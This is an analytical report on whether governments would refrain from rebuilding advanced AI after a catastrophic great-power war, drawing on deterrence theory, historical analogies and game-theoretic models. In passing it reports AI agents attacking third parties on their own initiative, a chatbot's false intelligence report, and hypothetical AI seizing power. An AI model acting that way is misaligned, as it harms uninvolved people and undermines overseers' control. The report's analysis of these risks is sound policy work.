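# Would nations refrain from rebuilding advanced AI after a catastrophic war?

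## The scenario, and what it would mean to refrain

A war between great powers could destroy much of the world's artificial intelligence (AI) industry, and survivors might blame AI for it. Whether their governments would then rebuild advanced AI is an open question. No such war has happened, so every answer rests on argument, analogy and indirect evidence.

On one view, the survivors would leave the technology alone because they had seen where it leads. The war would act as a warning shot, a harmful event short of extinction that persuades people to act against a larger danger. On the other view, the war would destroy the trust that nations need to give up the technology together. Governments that had just bombed each other would each suspect the other of rebuilding in secret, and each would rebuild for fear of coming second. The two views differ on whether the survivors would fear the technology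 or the enemy more.

Advanced AI here means systems from the research frontier up to superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that exceeds human ability across all strategically important fields. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and present methods do it imperfectly. Building such systems takes compute, the chips and processing that train and run AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) report a correlation above 95% between the compute used to build a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A missile can destroy a hall full of chips, but anyone with access can copy weights like any other file, so a copy may survive a war on a disk somewhere else.

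The terms used for agreements on AI come from agreements on older weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons that the parties have or could have, and nonproliferation means preventing a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. Both depend on verification, which means checking that the other parties keep the agreement. For AI, that might include satellite searches for undeclared data centres, tamper-evident cameras inside declared ones, and chips that report their approximate location. A postwar renunciation would have to bind the great powers themselves, but Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unenforceable. They rely on threats between great powers and use nonproliferation fairly narrowly, to keep chips and weights away from terrorists and small pariah states.

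### How such a war could start

What Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a much-debated account of how AI could lead to war between great powers, though on its face it is a theory of why they would hold back. Under MAIM, states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. The argument starts from AI that can do AI research without people, which could turn a small lead into a vast one. Even if 10,000 copies of an artificial researcher, each working at 100 times human pace, sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year.

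A state that alone held the resulting superintelligence might develop weapons that neutralize its rivals' nuclear deterrents, for instance by locating their submarines and mobile launchers. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would be no safer. Promises do little to reduce either threat to their survival. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

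The rivals also have the means to act. Frontier data centres are large, hot and above ground, and burying one could make construction take three to five times as long. A worried state can therefore escalate from espionage to covert tampering with training runs, then to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Since every state can work this out, none should expect to complete a bid for dominance, and the result should be a standoff.

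The standoff could break down into war. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. They also argue that states could treat the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence as an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the standoff would form at all. A nuclear launch is easy to see and trace, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, inside buildings whose contents outsiders struggle to judge, and sabotage may be untraceable. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vagueness can deter too. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack on the American grid would bring a nuclear reply, and that uncertainty seems to discourage states from testing it. That may be right, but if each side can only discover the other's limits by crossing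 them, they could start a war that neither wanted.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises and assigns a number to each. For simplicity, the scenario has the United States leading in AI and China carrying out the sabotage.

The first premise, with a probability of about 70%, is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Disempowerment here means either the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. The premise assumes a wide gap in capabilities that Chinese leaders see coming. Delaney notes, however, that even an early superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, and that dozens of surviving warheads might be enough to deter. But the analyst Sam Winter-Levy told Rodriguez in a podcast interview that nuclear deterrence does not end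 coercion between states or even the risk of outright war.

Given that expectation, the second premise (about 60%) is that China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. This assumes that Chinese leaders would fear subjugation more than retaliation. They would have reason to fear retaliation, because Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney also thought the premise less likely because missile strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects lay far outside accepted conduct.

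That last objection has weakened. Iran and the United States attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region during their 2026 war, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). The article describes such physical attacks as new that year. Iran justified hitting an Amazon site in Bahrain by citing the company's work for American military intelligence. Neither side was trying to stop a superintelligence or striking the home territory of a nuclear-armed rival, so the precedent only partly supports Delaney's premise.

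The third premise, again at about 60%, is that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. This assumes that US leaders want to avoid war more than they want supremacy, and that they can accept a settlement without seeming to submit. An offer by China to limit its own AI would help. Hawks in Washington might still prevail, officials might dismiss the threats as a bluff, or the programme might continue in hardened sites.

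Delaney's estimates imply about a 25% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that threats and sabotage slow AI development by six months or more, with the United States giving way. This is not the chance of war, which is mainly a risk if the third premise fails and the United States refuses to yield. The same estimates imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses. That is not the probability of war either, because the United States could continue development underground without a wider fight, and a botched attack that delayed nothing could start a war but would not be counted in the 17%. All of these numbers are based on one analyst's judgement rather than measurement.

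The roles could also be reversed. Jacob Stokes, a former American official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has set out what the United States might do if China came close to artificial general intelligence (AI that broadly matches human ability) first. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that his options run from cyber sabotage to missile and bomb attacks, which he calls the most dangerous option. An editorial in China's state-run Global Times, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, likened such talk to terrorism and warned that the ideas could become official policy.

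MAIM is a special case of a more general problem. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) asks what happens to the causes of war when AI automates research and military technology starts to change very fast. It starts from the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 paper "Rationalist Explanations for War", which treats war as a puzzle because fighting destroys things, so both sides should prefer some bargain. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, Delaney gives the example of a strong state with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. War is then worth 70 to the strong state and 10 to the weak one, and any split that gives the strong state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than fighting.

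Now suppose that a new technology will raise the strong state's odds to 99% next year. The weak state can still get 10 by fighting today. Next year it would lose more from a war than it could expect to win, so the strong state could demand everything. Waiting would be safe only if the strong state made a binding promise not to do this, and a state about to become unstoppable has no way to make one. Fearon called this a commitment problem, and Delaney expects it to raise the risk of a pre-emptive war over superintelligence more than states' secrecy about their own strength does.

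Cotton-Barratt lists several other causes of war alongside commitment problems. Rapid change gives states more secrets, which makes it harder for them to agree on who would win. Some disputes might allow no compromise, such as one between a state that wants no powerful AI anywhere and a state determined to build it. Leaders under stress will misread a situation that has no precedent. A dictator who expects AI to remove the need for human supporters has less reason to worry about an unpopular war, and national pride can rule out settlements that would leave everybody better off. Several of these conditions would persist after the war.

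### What the survivors would blame

"AI caused the war" could mean at least three things, and the case for giving AI up depends heavily on which of them people believe.

It could mean that rivalry over AI led to the war, as in the MAIM story. Governments would have fought over who would have advanced AI, but the AI itself would have done no harm and might not even have existed yet. A government could conclude that racing is suicidal. It could also conclude that its enemy will attack to keep a lead or to destroy a rival's, and that it would be foolish to face that enemy again without advanced AI. The exchange between Stokes and the Global Times is a small example. The newspaper drew a lesson from it about American intentions, and called for more international cooperation on AI rather than less AI.

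It could mean that an AI system made a mistake and people acted on it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported a close call of this kind in September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, an American analyst gave a chatbot intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot wrongly linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. According to the summary in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials examined the report more closely and found the error. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision.

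After a war that began this way, people would learn to keep chatbots out of intelligence reports, or to check them better. They would not obviously learn to stop building AI, and some would draw the opposite conclusion. In February 2026, during a war in which the United States used AI at scale to pick targets, an American missile killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school. Investigators pointed to an analyst's note that others had missed and to computer systems that did not share data. The proposed remedy for those gaps is more AI, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

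The war could also be one in which an AI tried to seize power. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same bargaining theory to a conflict between people and AI systems of broadly human ability. The paper finds the usual causes of war especially likely there, partly because people would find it hard to measure what such an AI can do or to understand its reasoning. This kind of war offers the strongest case for restraint, because the technology would be dangerous whoever built it, and winning the race would protect nobody. A government could still justify rebuilding by deciding that the other side's engineers had been careless and that its own would do better.

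Small incidents suggest that even this lesson would meet resistance. In 2026 a swarm of poorly monitored OpenAI agents mounted a cyberattack on an AI startup on their own initiative, and systems from several laboratories attacked third parties. According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, the heads of three rival AI companies then called for a slowdown, which sceptics saw as a marketing ploy or a bid for protection from competitors. A war would make people take the danger far more seriously than a hacking incident would, but it would also destroy evidence and give each government strong reasons to prefer an account that blames someone else.

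### How bad the war could be

Severity matters as much as blame, and it helps to separate three levels. The first is a limited war, meaning a great-power war that destroys chip plants and data centres but leaves states and economies working. The Gulf attacks are a small-scale example. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities on 1 March 2026, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes structural damage, power loss and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline in mid-September. AI development continued elsewhere.

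A limited war between the United States and China would affect AI much more, since it could cut off Taiwan's chips and the trade that pays for data centres. A commenter on the forum post *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* argues that disrupted trade and attacks on power grids could delay AI considerably before anyone fired a nuclear weapon at a city. The upper limit of a limited war is hard to define. According to Delaney, a few nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere could burn out electronics across a continent and set AI back by years, and a country without a grid may not have a working economy for long.

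The second, more severe level is nuclear war with surviving states, in which many people die but some major governments and industries still function. Cotton-Barratt expects most nuclear wars to look like this. In that view, the war would set the world economy back a long way but leave most technological knowledge intact, and survivors would be more hostile and keener to rush for powerful AI. The third level is civilisational collapse, in which a catastrophe sets technology and institutions back by decades or centuries.

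### Cannot, will not, may not

Ten years after any of these wars, the world might have no large data centres, but that alone would be very weak evidence of restraint. Some states might lack the chips, electricity or engineers to rebuild. Others might be under imposed restraint, a ban that victors or stronger states force on them. The claim that nations would refrain is about voluntary restraint, in which a state could build the technology but chooses not to. The differences would show once the obstacles were gone, because a state that lacked chips would start building when it had them, and a state under a ban might start when the inspectors left.

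Inability comes in degrees. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* models how long strikes could keep a state from completing a training run of a given size, measured in computing operations (FLOP). By that measure, the same damaged country might be able to train a modest system within months but a superintelligence only after many years. A government could also refrain only in part, by running old models from surviving weights while declining to train anything stronger. If a victor built advanced AI at home but forbade it to everyone else, the world as a whole would not have refrained, even though most of it would be without advanced AI.

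How much choice nations would have depends on how severe the war was. After a collapse, the question of rebuilding might not arise for generations, and by then people could have forgotten what went wrong. After a limited war, countries that still had the engineers and the money would face the question almost at once, and their rivals would have the same resources.

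## Arguments about how survivors would behave

The debate about how survivors would treat AI predates the current race to build it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) examined whether a catastrophe would push governments into a reckless race for advanced AI or make them more willing to compromise over it. The essay leans towards the first answer but also gives reasons for the second. Later writers have mostly argued over the same few points, reasoning from analogy and general views about how people behave under stress, so their conclusions are educated guesses.

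Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* uses the term "cultural plateau" for a lasting worldwide ban on powerful AI and sets out three conditions for one. Leaders would have to believe that AI is extremely dangerous, judge that the danger outweighs its benefits to them, and coordinate with other countries, because a country that stops alone still faces the risks its rivals create. A war blamed on AI would probably help with the first condition but could make the other two harder to meet. A government that expects another war will value AI more than it did before and trust its rivals' promises less.

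### What people learn from a disaster

The simplest argument for restraint is that a large enough disaster would persuade survivors to give up AI. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a tiny accident would change few minds, but that if an AI system killed half of humanity, the survivors would surely agree to ban the technology for good. A great-power war could kill nearly that many people. However, a high death toll does not always lead governments to ban a technology. By the same paper's figures, air pollution kills roughly 7 million people a year and cars kill over a million, yet cars keep getting bigger. The comparison is loose, because those deaths come steadily and drivers benefit from their cars every day, while a war would be a much greater shock. But most of the war's victims would die from missiles, fire or hunger, and AI would be a less direct cause.

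Survivors would also have to draw the right lesson from the war. In GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015), Nick Beckstead answered the warning-shot argument by saying that people learn too narrowly from disasters. Advocates of better defences against pandemics still cite the influenza of 1918, but that pandemic did little to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. A commenter, Soeren Mindermann, objected that the flu was not a failure of cooperation between countries, and that a catastrophe they could have prevented by cooperating might teach them to cooperate on later problems. Beckstead doubted this, because failures of coordination probably helped cause many devastating wars, and those wars do not seem to have made countries better at coordinating on climate change.

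Beckstead's point weakens the case for restraint less than it might seem to. After a war over AI, the past disaster and the future danger would involve the same technology, so even a narrow lesson might be enough to prompt restraint. But the lesson could be too narrow for that. People might learn only that analysts should keep chatbots out of intelligence reports or, after missile strikes on data centres, that they should build the next ones underground.

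Even a lesson about exactly the right danger can fade or backfire. In a note to *How to make the future better*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill says that catastrophes do serve as warnings, but only to a limited extent. The world is not much better prepared for another pandemic than it was before Covid-19. In some ways it is worse off, because pandemics have become a partisan subject and confidence in vaccines seems to have fallen. MacAskill also doubts that the 1918 flu did anything to prepare the world for Covid-19. But drug companies developed Covid vaccines very quickly, and experience with earlier pandemics probably helped. If so, past pandemics mainly taught people to respond faster and with better technology. Survivors who responded to AI in the same way would build better defences, and probably more AI.

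*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It*, which argues for halting work on superintelligence, draws a closer parallel with gain-of-function research, in which laboratories make viruses more lethal or more virulent in order to study them. Scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory. The possibility alone was a good reason to ban the riskiest experiments, and since few researchers do them, a ban would have disrupted little work. As of August 2025, such research continued around the world with few restrictions, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it with public money. If governments could not agree to give up a small line of research with few defenders, they would find it much harder to give up AI, which has far more money and many more users behind it. However, nobody has shown that a laboratory caused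 Covid-19, and the evidence that AI helped to cause a war might be much clearer, which would favour restraint.

Supporters of restraint can also point out that survivors would know about dangers that people today only suspect. Cappelen and colleagues quote a 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei said that industries did what the state wanted in the two world wars because everybody understood that there was an emergency, whereas AI had only "a line on a graph" that a few people believed in. After a war over AI, people would have direct evidence of the danger. Leaders might also see a threat to their own lives and positions, which tends to motivate them more than a risk to other people does.

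But in the world wars, states redirected industry to making weapons. A postwar emergency could just as easily lead a government to take over its remaining chip plants and build AI as fast as it could. Knowing that advanced AI is possible would make governments more tempted to build it, as well as more afraid of it. Before the war, a cautious finance minister could doubt that the enormous investment would ever pay off. If people had seen during the war what the technology could do, that doubt would be gone, and surviving researchers would know which methods had worked. And if the war broke out before anyone built superintelligence, survivors would learn little from it about whether the AI itself was dangerous.

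Shared danger might also bring enemies together. Center on Long-Term Risk cites the Robbers Cave experiment of 1954, in which two hostile groups at a camp made peace once they faced problems they could only solve together. It also cites the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War to try to prevent another. It then gives reasons to expect the opposite. Wars usually lead to more wars, and the Second World War would not have happened without the First. War and the fear of war also drove most of the world's nuclear weapons programmes. India's followed conflict with China, and Pakistan's followed its defeat by India in 1971. War brings public money and a tolerance for risk, and it makes cooperation with the enemy difficult.

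The camp experiment seems a poor guide to how survivors would behave. The campers had not killed one another's families, and neither group could get what it wanted alone, whereas a country that secretly rebuilt AI might hope to do very well alone. The comparison would fit better if an AI had tried to seize power from everyone than if states had used AI against each other or fought over it, because only the first case would give the former enemies a common enemy.

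### Trust, values and power after the war

MacAskill disputes another assumption of the hopeful view, that survivors would build more cautious institutions. In the Forethought essay, he predicts that a culture emerging from a catastrophe would be less cooperative, less trusting, less impartial and less open-minded about morality. The catastrophe might also destroy existing democracies. MacAskill thinks the world is more democratic today than it would be in most reruns of history, so democracy might not return to its present extent.

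Beckstead has a similar worry for a different reason. The past few centuries brought democracy, the abolition of slavery, progress towards equality for women and much less violence per person. Scholars disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, and Beckstead suspects that they understand the causes of social progress even less. Both world wars and the 1918 flu each killed less than 5% of the world's population, so they are a poor test of how this progress would hold up under a much larger shock. Beckstead compares this to looking after a sapling without knowing how saplings work. The owner could not be confident that it would still grow into a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches.

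A catastrophe might therefore stall or reverse social progress and shift power from open societies to authoritarian ones. In one of Beckstead's examples, survivors rebuild AI under an authoritarian government in a violent world, where less capable and less thoughtful scientists would be more likely to create a misaligned superintelligence. Beckstead admits that the overall judgement would be hard to justify formally. Another commenter, Colin Rust, pointed out that the Black Death seems to have helped surviving peasants in Western Europe, because wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that the plague came before the era of rapid progress, so it is weak evidence of what a similar shock would do now. That seems fair, but it also means there is little historical evidence for the gloomier prediction.

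Cooperation can fail even without a change in values. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare, posting as poppinfresh (2022), argues that international tension, a shared worry that war is imminent, makes it harder for hostile countries to coordinate against other dangers. Clare's example is a strong treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which the United States and Russia reportedly obstructed. Clare argues that tension also speeds up the development of dangerous technology, because leaders who expect a war will take large risks to gain an advantage. Clare quotes the defence analyst Richard Danzig on how such leaders think: "If they might be doing X, we must do X".

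Clare is very uncertain about how large these effects are, so left them out of a numerical model of great-power risk. The effects could even have benefits. Countries that do not cooperate will adopt different policies, so a single bad policy is less likely to hurt all of them. Tension also encourages countries to develop defences. Neither benefit would do much to stop countries from rebuilding advanced AI. If every country chose its own AI policy, some would probably choose to build, and it might take only one to produce a superintelligence. A government could also describe almost any AI programme as defensive.

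OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, thinks MacAskill and Beckstead are too confident. The forum post starts from a scenario similar to the one this report considers. A country that is behind in the race to superintelligence starts a war out of fear. The war turns nuclear, and smoke from burning cities blocks enough sunlight to cause a nuclear winter. The world's population quickly falls below one billion.

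OscarD first disputes that democracies would suffer most. American and European cities would be major targets, but China, Russia, the Middle East and much of Africa would be hit about as badly. Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa would probably do best, because they are far from the targets, near the sea and able to grow more food than they need. A study OscarD quotes lists Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the island nations most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight. These regions are unusually democratic. Part of OscarD's geography comes from chatbots, but the broad pattern is plausible.

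Democracy might also come back where it had died out. If rebuilding took decades or a few centuries, people would still remember it, and some would want it again. OscarD cites evidence that inclusive political institutions support long-run economic growth. If so, the communities that reindustrialise first are likely to be democratic. OscarD's weaker evidence is a list of 74 major civilisations, compiled by the chatbot Claude, in which democracy arose independently about four times: in ancient Greece, in ancient India, among the Iroquois and in Tlaxcala in Mexico.

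OscarD, the main critic of the pessimists, accepts that ruthless people might do better in the first months by looting, but thinks that over the following years, communities whose members work together may survive better than armed loners. OscarD therefore expects values after a collapse to be about as good as today's. OscarD is much less hopeful that the catastrophe would teach caution about AI, and agrees with MacAskill that this warning effect would probably be small. It could even reverse, OscarD adds, if countries became more suspicious and combative.

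Democracy also does not guarantee restraint. The United States is a democracy and leads the world in AI, and voters who fear a neighbour may well support an AI programme. New Zealand might survive a nuclear winter with its parliament intact but be unable to make advanced chips. OscarD's argument about growth also counts against restraint, because if the fastest-growing communities end up running the world, any that gave up a useful technology would be at a disadvantage. Center on Long-Term Risk similarly calls technology more inevitable than democracy, because conflict forces societies to improve their technology whether or not they are free.

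These replies also apply mostly to a collapse. After a limited war, the United States and China would still matter most for AI, and Vanuatu's good prospects would have little effect on what they did. Cooperation within a community also differs from trust between governments. People who survived the war by relying on their neighbours might trust them more than ever without trusting the enemy at all.

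David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global catastrophes, raised another objection in a comment on the post. Even if democracy and good values would eventually recover, the world might be more vulnerable to global totalitarianism in the meantime, and a totalitarian regime could make itself permanent. Temporarily worse values could also become permanent if people built them into advanced AI. This second danger assumes that survivors rebuild AI before their values recover, which seems possible if fear drives the rebuilding.

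Clare estimates that a great-power war would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a permanent totalitarian regime. This combines a 1% chance that a totalitarian state takes over the world after the war with a 1% chance that its control is complete enough to count as an existential catastrophe, meaning that no other values survive anywhere or ever return. A victor would need much less control to impose restraint on other countries, such as the power to inspect their chip plants for 50 years. The victor would have a strong reason to keep AI for itself, since better surveillance would help it find and suppress dissent. But Cappelen and colleagues note that leaders could ban further AI development simply because it threatens an order that favours them.

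### From blaming AI to banning it

Survivors who blamed AI for the war would not necessarily ban it. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers had no easy way to prevent it by adjusting the system. They expect people to be tempted to think that a human made the mistake, or that engineers can find and remove the fault. A war would make both excuses easier to believe.

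The most obvious alternative to blaming AI is blaming the enemy. If an AI-guided missile destroyed a city, the people who lived there would want to know who had launched it. They might hate AI weapons as well, but they would more naturally direct their anger at the enemy, and their government would have every reason to encourage this. They would soon blame the enemy's AI rather than AI in general, and countries usually respond to an enemy's weapon by acquiring one too.

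Proof that an AI had acted on its own would make it harder to blame the enemy, but only if people believed it. Cappelen and colleagues raise the possibility that supporters of a ban could fake an AI accident to frighten the public. After a war, each side would have good reason to suspect the other of faking such an accident. A government that said its AI had launched the missiles without orders would sound as if it were making excuses.

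Survivors might instead blame their own leaders for starting the race or for handing too much to machines. This seems more likely to lead to restraint. A new government can cancel its predecessor's AI programme without admitting fault, and a popular movement against AI, perhaps a religious one, could bring such a government to power. But the new leaders could also promise to run the programme more competently. If only one side changed its government, its new leaders would face a rival still run by its wartime leaders.

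People might even conclude that there had been too little AI, or that it had not been good enough. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines how AI companies might respond if a terrorist used a chatbot to make a biological weapon. They could say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics or, if the terrorist had tricked the chatbot into helping, that a more intelligent one would have noticed. After a war, the losing side could similarly blame its defeat on inferior AI, and generals could say that better systems would have recognised a false alarm in time. The strike on the Iranian school led to similar calls for more AI.

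People learn the most from a disaster when they can find out exactly what went wrong. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers who understood every part of the spacecraft identified the probable causes and changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. *If Anyone Builds It* contrasts these engineers with AI developers, who cannot trace a system's bad behaviour to its source in the same way and instead retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare. Losing evidence in a war would make the source even harder to find.

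If nobody could explain the failure, the case for a ban could be stronger, because nobody could honestly promise to have fixed it. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban is more likely when there is no easy fix. But the lack of a clear explanation could also prevent a ban, because each government could choose whichever explanation suited it. Much would depend on whether the public still trusted the surviving developers.

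The AI involved would also probably be weaker than the AI survivors most needed to fear. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a superintelligence that turned on humanity would not make clumsy mistakes and leave people time to recover, so a disaster with survivors almost certainly involved something less capable. People could respond by controlling that weaker kind of system while continuing the research that leads to superintelligence.

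A disaster could still lead to a ban even if the ban did not match it. The same page gives the example of the United States, which responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by overthrowing the government of Iraq, although Iraq had little to do with them. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Politicians could likewise use a disaster caused by a fairly weak AI to ban superintelligence, provided that people in several governments had prepared for a ban beforehand. Officials who wanted a crash programme to build AI could also use the disaster, and during a war they would probably be the ones with budgets and access.

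The form of the ban also matters, and Cappelen and colleagues describe several. Governments could allow existing systems and forbid anything more powerful, although the line would be hard to draw. They could outlaw all machine learning, or even programming languages. They could also restrict the specialised chips that large models need, or rely on a strong taboo like the one against human cloning.

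An accident can make agreement easier by giving everyone an obvious place to draw the line, which game theorists call a Schelling point. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that the obvious choice might be to ban the specific capability that caused the accident. After a war, that capability would probably be something like autonomous targeting or a role for AI in launching nuclear weapons. Governments that agreed on almost nothing else might sign such a ban and still train more powerful models for other purposes.

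## What models of arms races predict

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate how much governments with a given fear of AI would have to trust each other to refrain from rebuilding it. Neither game theory nor argument alone can establish whether survivors would fear AI more than they distrusted the enemy, so modelers have to guess how frightened and how suspicious each government would be.

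### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Most models of arms races start from one of two games. In the first, the prisoner's dilemma, police question two suspects separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. Betrayal earns a lighter sentence whatever the other does, so both betray, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed silent. An arms race fits this pattern if each state prefers to arm whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if neither armed.

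The other is the assurance game, or stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can leave to catch a hare alone. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, each player gets a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 2. Each player should therefore do whatever they expect the other to do. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which neither does. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing course alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, in which both players betray each other.

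### A worked example

Suppose two states must each decide whether to build advanced AI or refrain. If only one builds, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both build, neither gets ahead. If at least one builds, there is a probability p of a disaster in which each state loses 100. The numbers are invented, but it matters that the disaster is ten times as bad as losing the race. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

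| Outcome | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −10 | −40 |
| Both build | −5 | −20 | −50 |
| Its rival builds alone | −15 | −30 | −60 |

If the chance of disaster is 5%, the state does better to build whether or not its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if the rival refrains, and −5 instead of −15 if the rival builds, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, the state still does better to build if its rival builds, but it does better to refrain if its rival refrains, which makes the game a stag hunt. The game changes at 10%, where the expected loss from disaster equals the gain from building alone.

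Above 10%, the decision depends on how likely the state thinks its rival is to refrain. Disaster aside, building is always worth 10 more than refraining, because it either wins a lead or prevents a defeat. But building adds to the danger only if the rival refrains, because a rival that builds creates the same danger anyway. If q is the probability that the rival refrains, the added danger lowers the state's expected payoff by 100 × p × q. The state should refrain only if this exceeds 10, so q must exceed 0.1/p. That threshold is 50% when p = 20%, and 20% when p = 50%. Even if building made disaster certain, a state would still build if it thought its rival less than 10% likely to refrain.

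A war could change both a government's estimate of the danger from AI and how likely it thinks its enemy is to refrain. Suppose a government puts the danger at 5% before the war, so low that no amount of trust would persuade it to refrain. The war raises its estimate to 40%, and it now needs to think its enemy is 25% likely to refrain. Its leaders will refrain if they put that chance at 30%, but they will build if they put it at 15%, even though they are much more frightened of AI than before. The same game can therefore produce either the hopeful or the gloomy prediction, with slightly different numbers.

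The war could also end restraint that already existed. Two states would hold back if each put the danger at 20% and the chance that the other would hold back at 60%. If a war then raised the first estimate to 40% but lowered the second to 20%, both would build.

How much each state trusts the other not to build advanced AI depends partly on how much it thinks the other fears it. If one government blames the enemy for the war and still puts the danger of AI at 5%, it will build regardless, and a frightened rival that knows this will build too. Two frightened governments could also make the mistake of building if neither knew how frightened the other was.

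### Changing the assumptions

More states make restraint harder. Suppose a state has four rivals instead of one, that they decide independently, and that building is still worth 10 to it in the race whatever they do. Its own restraint then prevents anything only if all four rivals also refrain. At a danger of 50%, it would refrain only if it thought each rival at least 67% likely to do the same, compared with 20% for a single rival. A war that left only two countries able to build advanced AI would therefore make restraint easier.

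Secrecy matters even more. In the basic game, neither state learns what the other has chosen until it is too late to respond. Suppose instead that each has an 80% chance of discovering a rival's project early enough to catch up. A secret builder then gets ahead one time in five, and the average advantage of building falls from 10 to 2. At a danger of 20%, the trust needed for restraint, meaning how likely each state must think the other is to refrain, falls from 50% to 10%. At a danger of 5%, where no amount of trust was enough before, 40% is now sufficient. Good verification can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a war that disabled satellites and ended inspections could undo that change.

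The war might also leave one side far ahead, with its chip plants intact and its enemy's in ruins. If the leader would win any race, the other side gains nothing by joining one, and if the danger is above 10%, the other side would not want to build alone either. The leader can therefore refrain without trusting anybody, though it will build if it puts the danger below 10%. This version of the game favours restraint, but only while the lead lasts.

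The basic game also assumes that a second project adds no danger. If each project instead has its own 20% chance of causing the disaster, two projects together have a 36% chance. A state that followed its rival would then add 16 points of expected damage to avoid a loss of 10, so it would do better to refrain even if it knew that the rival was building. The same holds if each project's chance of causing the disaster is anywhere between about 11% and 89%.

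That would be very good news if governments thought their own projects were as dangerous as their enemies', but they may not. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 40% for the enemy's engineers and 5% for its own will build, because its own project adds at most 5 points of expected damage and gains it 10 points in the race. After a war in which each side accused the other of carelessness, many governments might think this way.

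### Models of an AI race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar dividing line for a different choice. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) carefully or to accelerate and neglect safety. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm when AGI arrives. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. Accelerating then raises its expected payoff by 20, before subtracting the harm. If the harm is below 20, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 20, they are in a coordination game like the stag hunt.

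In a repeated version of the model, countries choose each round whether to develop AI carefully or accelerate, and they earn returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives at an unknown time. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat can keep both careful if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development earns more than racing in the meantime. A war that delayed AGI might therefore make restraint easier to sustain. But a ruined country might value quick returns more than a rich one would, which would make accelerating more attractive.

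The model is little help in judging whether survivors would give up AI altogether, because one of its two countries always develops AGI eventually. Both countries in the model also see the same risks and rewards. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs common knowledge of the danger and some way to verify promises, and both would be scarce after a war.

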